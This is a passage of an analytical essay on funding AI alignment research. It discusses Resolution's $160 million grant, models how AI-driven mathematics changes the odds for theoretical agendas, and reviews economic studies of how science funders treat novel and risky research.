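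Resolution looks for that confidence in a better scientific account of how training shapes a network and in asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if developers use enough data and training. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to change that. It plans to make simplifying assumptions, prove what it can, and then try to bring real training closer to the assumptions.

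It wants several research areas in one organization because half a solution from one may complete half a solution from another. One example involves debate, a method in which two AIs argue in front of a judge. A proof that honesty is the best strategy is useless if ordinary training never leads the AIs to that strategy, but learning theory might show which strategies training can reach. Suppose each of two research areas has a 5% chance of solving a problem alone and a 30% chance of solving half of it. If they work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.75%. If two half-solutions fit together half the time, working together raises this to 14.25%. When agendas complement each other, a funder gains from backing both, even if the returns on funding each one don't diminish.

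Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the grant as a guaranteed $108 million plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and the organization's computing needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation. The head of Coefficient Giving called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The guaranteed part is 2.7 times the annual figure Nadeau gave in May, though Resolution will presumably spend it over several years.

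The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute set up, spreads its money more widely. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts its total funding at £27 million, which averages at most £450,000 for each project in the first round. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project, partly to support conceptual work outside the leading companies. Many small grants make sense if nobody knows which ideas are good and each idea needs only a few people. A large organization makes more sense if progress needs a critical mass, as in Kitcher's second model. Resolution argues that progress does need one, and hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It says that only a large organization can afford the engineers, the computing power and the security that AI companies may demand before they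 share their best models.

Resolution acknowledges that concentration has drawbacks. Experienced researchers are scarce, and those it hires can't start other organizations. It also doesn't plan to train early-career researchers, who may produce the next new agenda. To keep its own research varied, it gives each director control over a team's direction and hiring. A new agent foundations team at Resolution says it expects to disagree with other parts of the organization about priorities.

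Resolution's bets could be worth something even if none succeeds. If it finds evidence that alignment is hard, it intends to publish it, and it has stayed independent of AI companies partly so that it can do this loudly. In the worked example, a failed long shot removes no risk. If failure removed 0.2 points instead, perhaps by persuading governments to slow down, the break-even probability would fall from 1% to 0.5%. But the obstacles Resolution finds will only have this effect if people believe they apply to alignment in general and not just to its own approach.

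### How AI mathematics changes the odds

Resolution based its timing on two advances in AI since late 2025: coding agents had become good enough to run experiments, and AI models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Its example of a solved problem was the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart and turned out to be false. AI systems have since settled much more famous problems. This should raise the chance of success for agendas that need difficult proofs, though the size of the increase depends on what else they need.

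Cotton-Barratt's model of research gives a rough answer. In the earlier example, the long shot had a 10% chance of being possible, might need up to 1,000 times the effort spent so far, and had a p of 1% if full funding doubled the total effort. Suppose AI does a share of the new work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of new research | Chance of success if the agenda is possible | p | Expected risk reduction |
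|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 10% | 1.0% | 0.4 points |
| Half | 2× | 16% | 1.6% | 0.6 points |
| 90% | 10× | 35% | 3.5% | 1.4 points |
| 99% | 100× | 67% | 6.7% | 2.7 points |

If proofs make up half the work, even an AI that could prove anything would less than double p, because people would still have to do the other half. No speed-up could raise p above 10% in this example, because AI can't make an impossible agenda possible. But AI could show sooner that the agenda is impossible, by disproving a conjecture the agenda depends on, and so free the money for something else.

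Resolution itself stresses that much of the work isn't proof. Someone has to decide which theorems are worth proving, and choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. One of the tools on Winer's list of what ARC needs hasn't yet been stated as a conjecture, so no theorem prover can start on it. Even a correct proof will describe a simplified version of training, and checking the proof by computer won't show whether the simplification matters. Resolution therefore plans to test its theorems with experiments. It isn't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AIs involved are honest.

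Some theoretical agendas should therefore benefit more from AI than others. Research on heuristic arguments, ARC's field, has been producing well-defined conjectures in complexity theory, the sort of problem AI can now attack. Agent foundations probably gains less if most of its difficulty lies in finding the right concepts. A funder should also check when an adviser made an estimate. Christiano gave his 10% in 2026, so it may already include some of the benefit from AI.

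AI can also speed up modest agendas. Coding agents can run the experiments that pragmatic researchers need, often with clearer feedback than a theorist gets. If automation doubled the value of both agendas in the worked example, the break-even probability would stay at 1%. It would fall only if AI helped the long shot more than the modest agenda.

The same progress also brings the deadline closer. Irving told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. The table doesn't account for deadlines. If AI makes research ten times faster, the long shot is still a better bet than the modest agenda if it has at least a 29% chance of having enough time. If AI only doubles the speed, that chance must be at least 63%. A theorist who expects superintelligence in two years therefore needs to believe in a large speed-up very soon, while one who expects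 it in 15 years needs hardly any speed-up.

Google DeepMind's team draws the opposite lesson from short timelines, preferring work that produces results within the period it considers most important. Its reasoning is sound if research remains at human speed. But if AI can do ten years of theory in two, funders and researchers can't judge whether an agenda will finish in time by how long it would take humans. Irving also thinks governments should start slowing the race to superintelligence now. A slowdown would help theory by postponing the deadline and giving researchers longer to use existing AI systems.

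### Evidence from science funding

Scientists in other fields have long complained, as Braun did, that funders avoid ambitious work. Economists have tested the complaint, mostly in medical research.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment at a leading medical university. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 grant proposals to each of 142 expert reviewers. They measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its subject terms that had never appeared together in the published literature. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise. In an earlier version of the study, each standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. A proposal with novelty two standard deviations above the average would drop from the 92nd percentile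 to the 83rd, and would not be funded if only the top tenth received grants.

Doubts about feasibility explained less than half of this penalty. That matters because a reviewer who marks down a long shot for its low chance of success may be judging correctly. But novelty isn't the same as a low chance of success, since a project that combines topics in an unusual way can be quite safe, and work on a famous old problem can be a very long shot.

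Discussion among reviewers can make them more cautious. For *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues had 369 reviewers assess 97 projects and then showed them scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. A long shot that divides opinion will therefore tend to score worse after reviewers share their views, even if its critics and supporters are equally numerous and well informed.

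Funders that say they want risky research can still choose cautiously. The European Research Council says it supports high-risk, high-gain research, yet Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Novel Research*, found that early-career applicants with a record of highly novel papers were less likely to win its grants. But in *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked biomedical scientists to choose between hypothetical projects with different sets of review scores. The scientists didn't go by the average alone, and tended to favour projects on which the reviewers disagreed. The caution may therefore come partly from the habit of averaging scores rather than from what individual scientists want to fund.

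Other studies cover what happens after scientists get the money. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people instead of projects. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds defined projects and may not renew a scientist's grant if it has produced few results.

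The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on NIH grants. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists and tracked changes in each person's output. HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for age. This is what one would expect if freedom from early judgement led people to take bigger risks.

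It is hard to tell how much of the effect came from that freedom. HHMI also provides money and prestige, and its selectors may have spotted scientists who were about to do their best work anyway. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effect of grant length by asking American academics how hypothetical grants would change their research. Longer grants made only those with tenure more willing to take risks, and only slightly. Grant terms seemed to affect who applied more than how the winners worked. Most alignment researchers have no tenure, so a five-year grant might do little to encourage them to take risks unless they also knew they could find a job afterwards.

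A highly cited paper is also a much more common event than the success of an alignment long shot. The HHMI scientists had many chances to write one, while nobody can count on a second attempt at aligning superintelligence. The study therefore supports giving proven researchers time and freedom, but can't show whether an agenda with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success deserves support. Citations would also be of limited use as a measure of success in alignment, since researchers can cite each other's work heavily without reducing any risk.

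Resolution's grant has some of the features that worked at HHMI. It backs experienced scientists who can change direction, and the conditional part depends on hiring and computing needs, not on early results. The studies of reviewers apply less directly, because a funder that can commit $160 million in six weeks is unlikely to have relied on a large panel's average score. Deciding that quickly removes one source of caution, but it also makes a single organization's judgement more important. Resolution will pass on a small part of its grant to others and hopes to attract more funders once it has results. Until then, a researcher whose theoretical agenda appeals to neither Coefficient Giving nor Resolution may struggle to find another funder to consider it.
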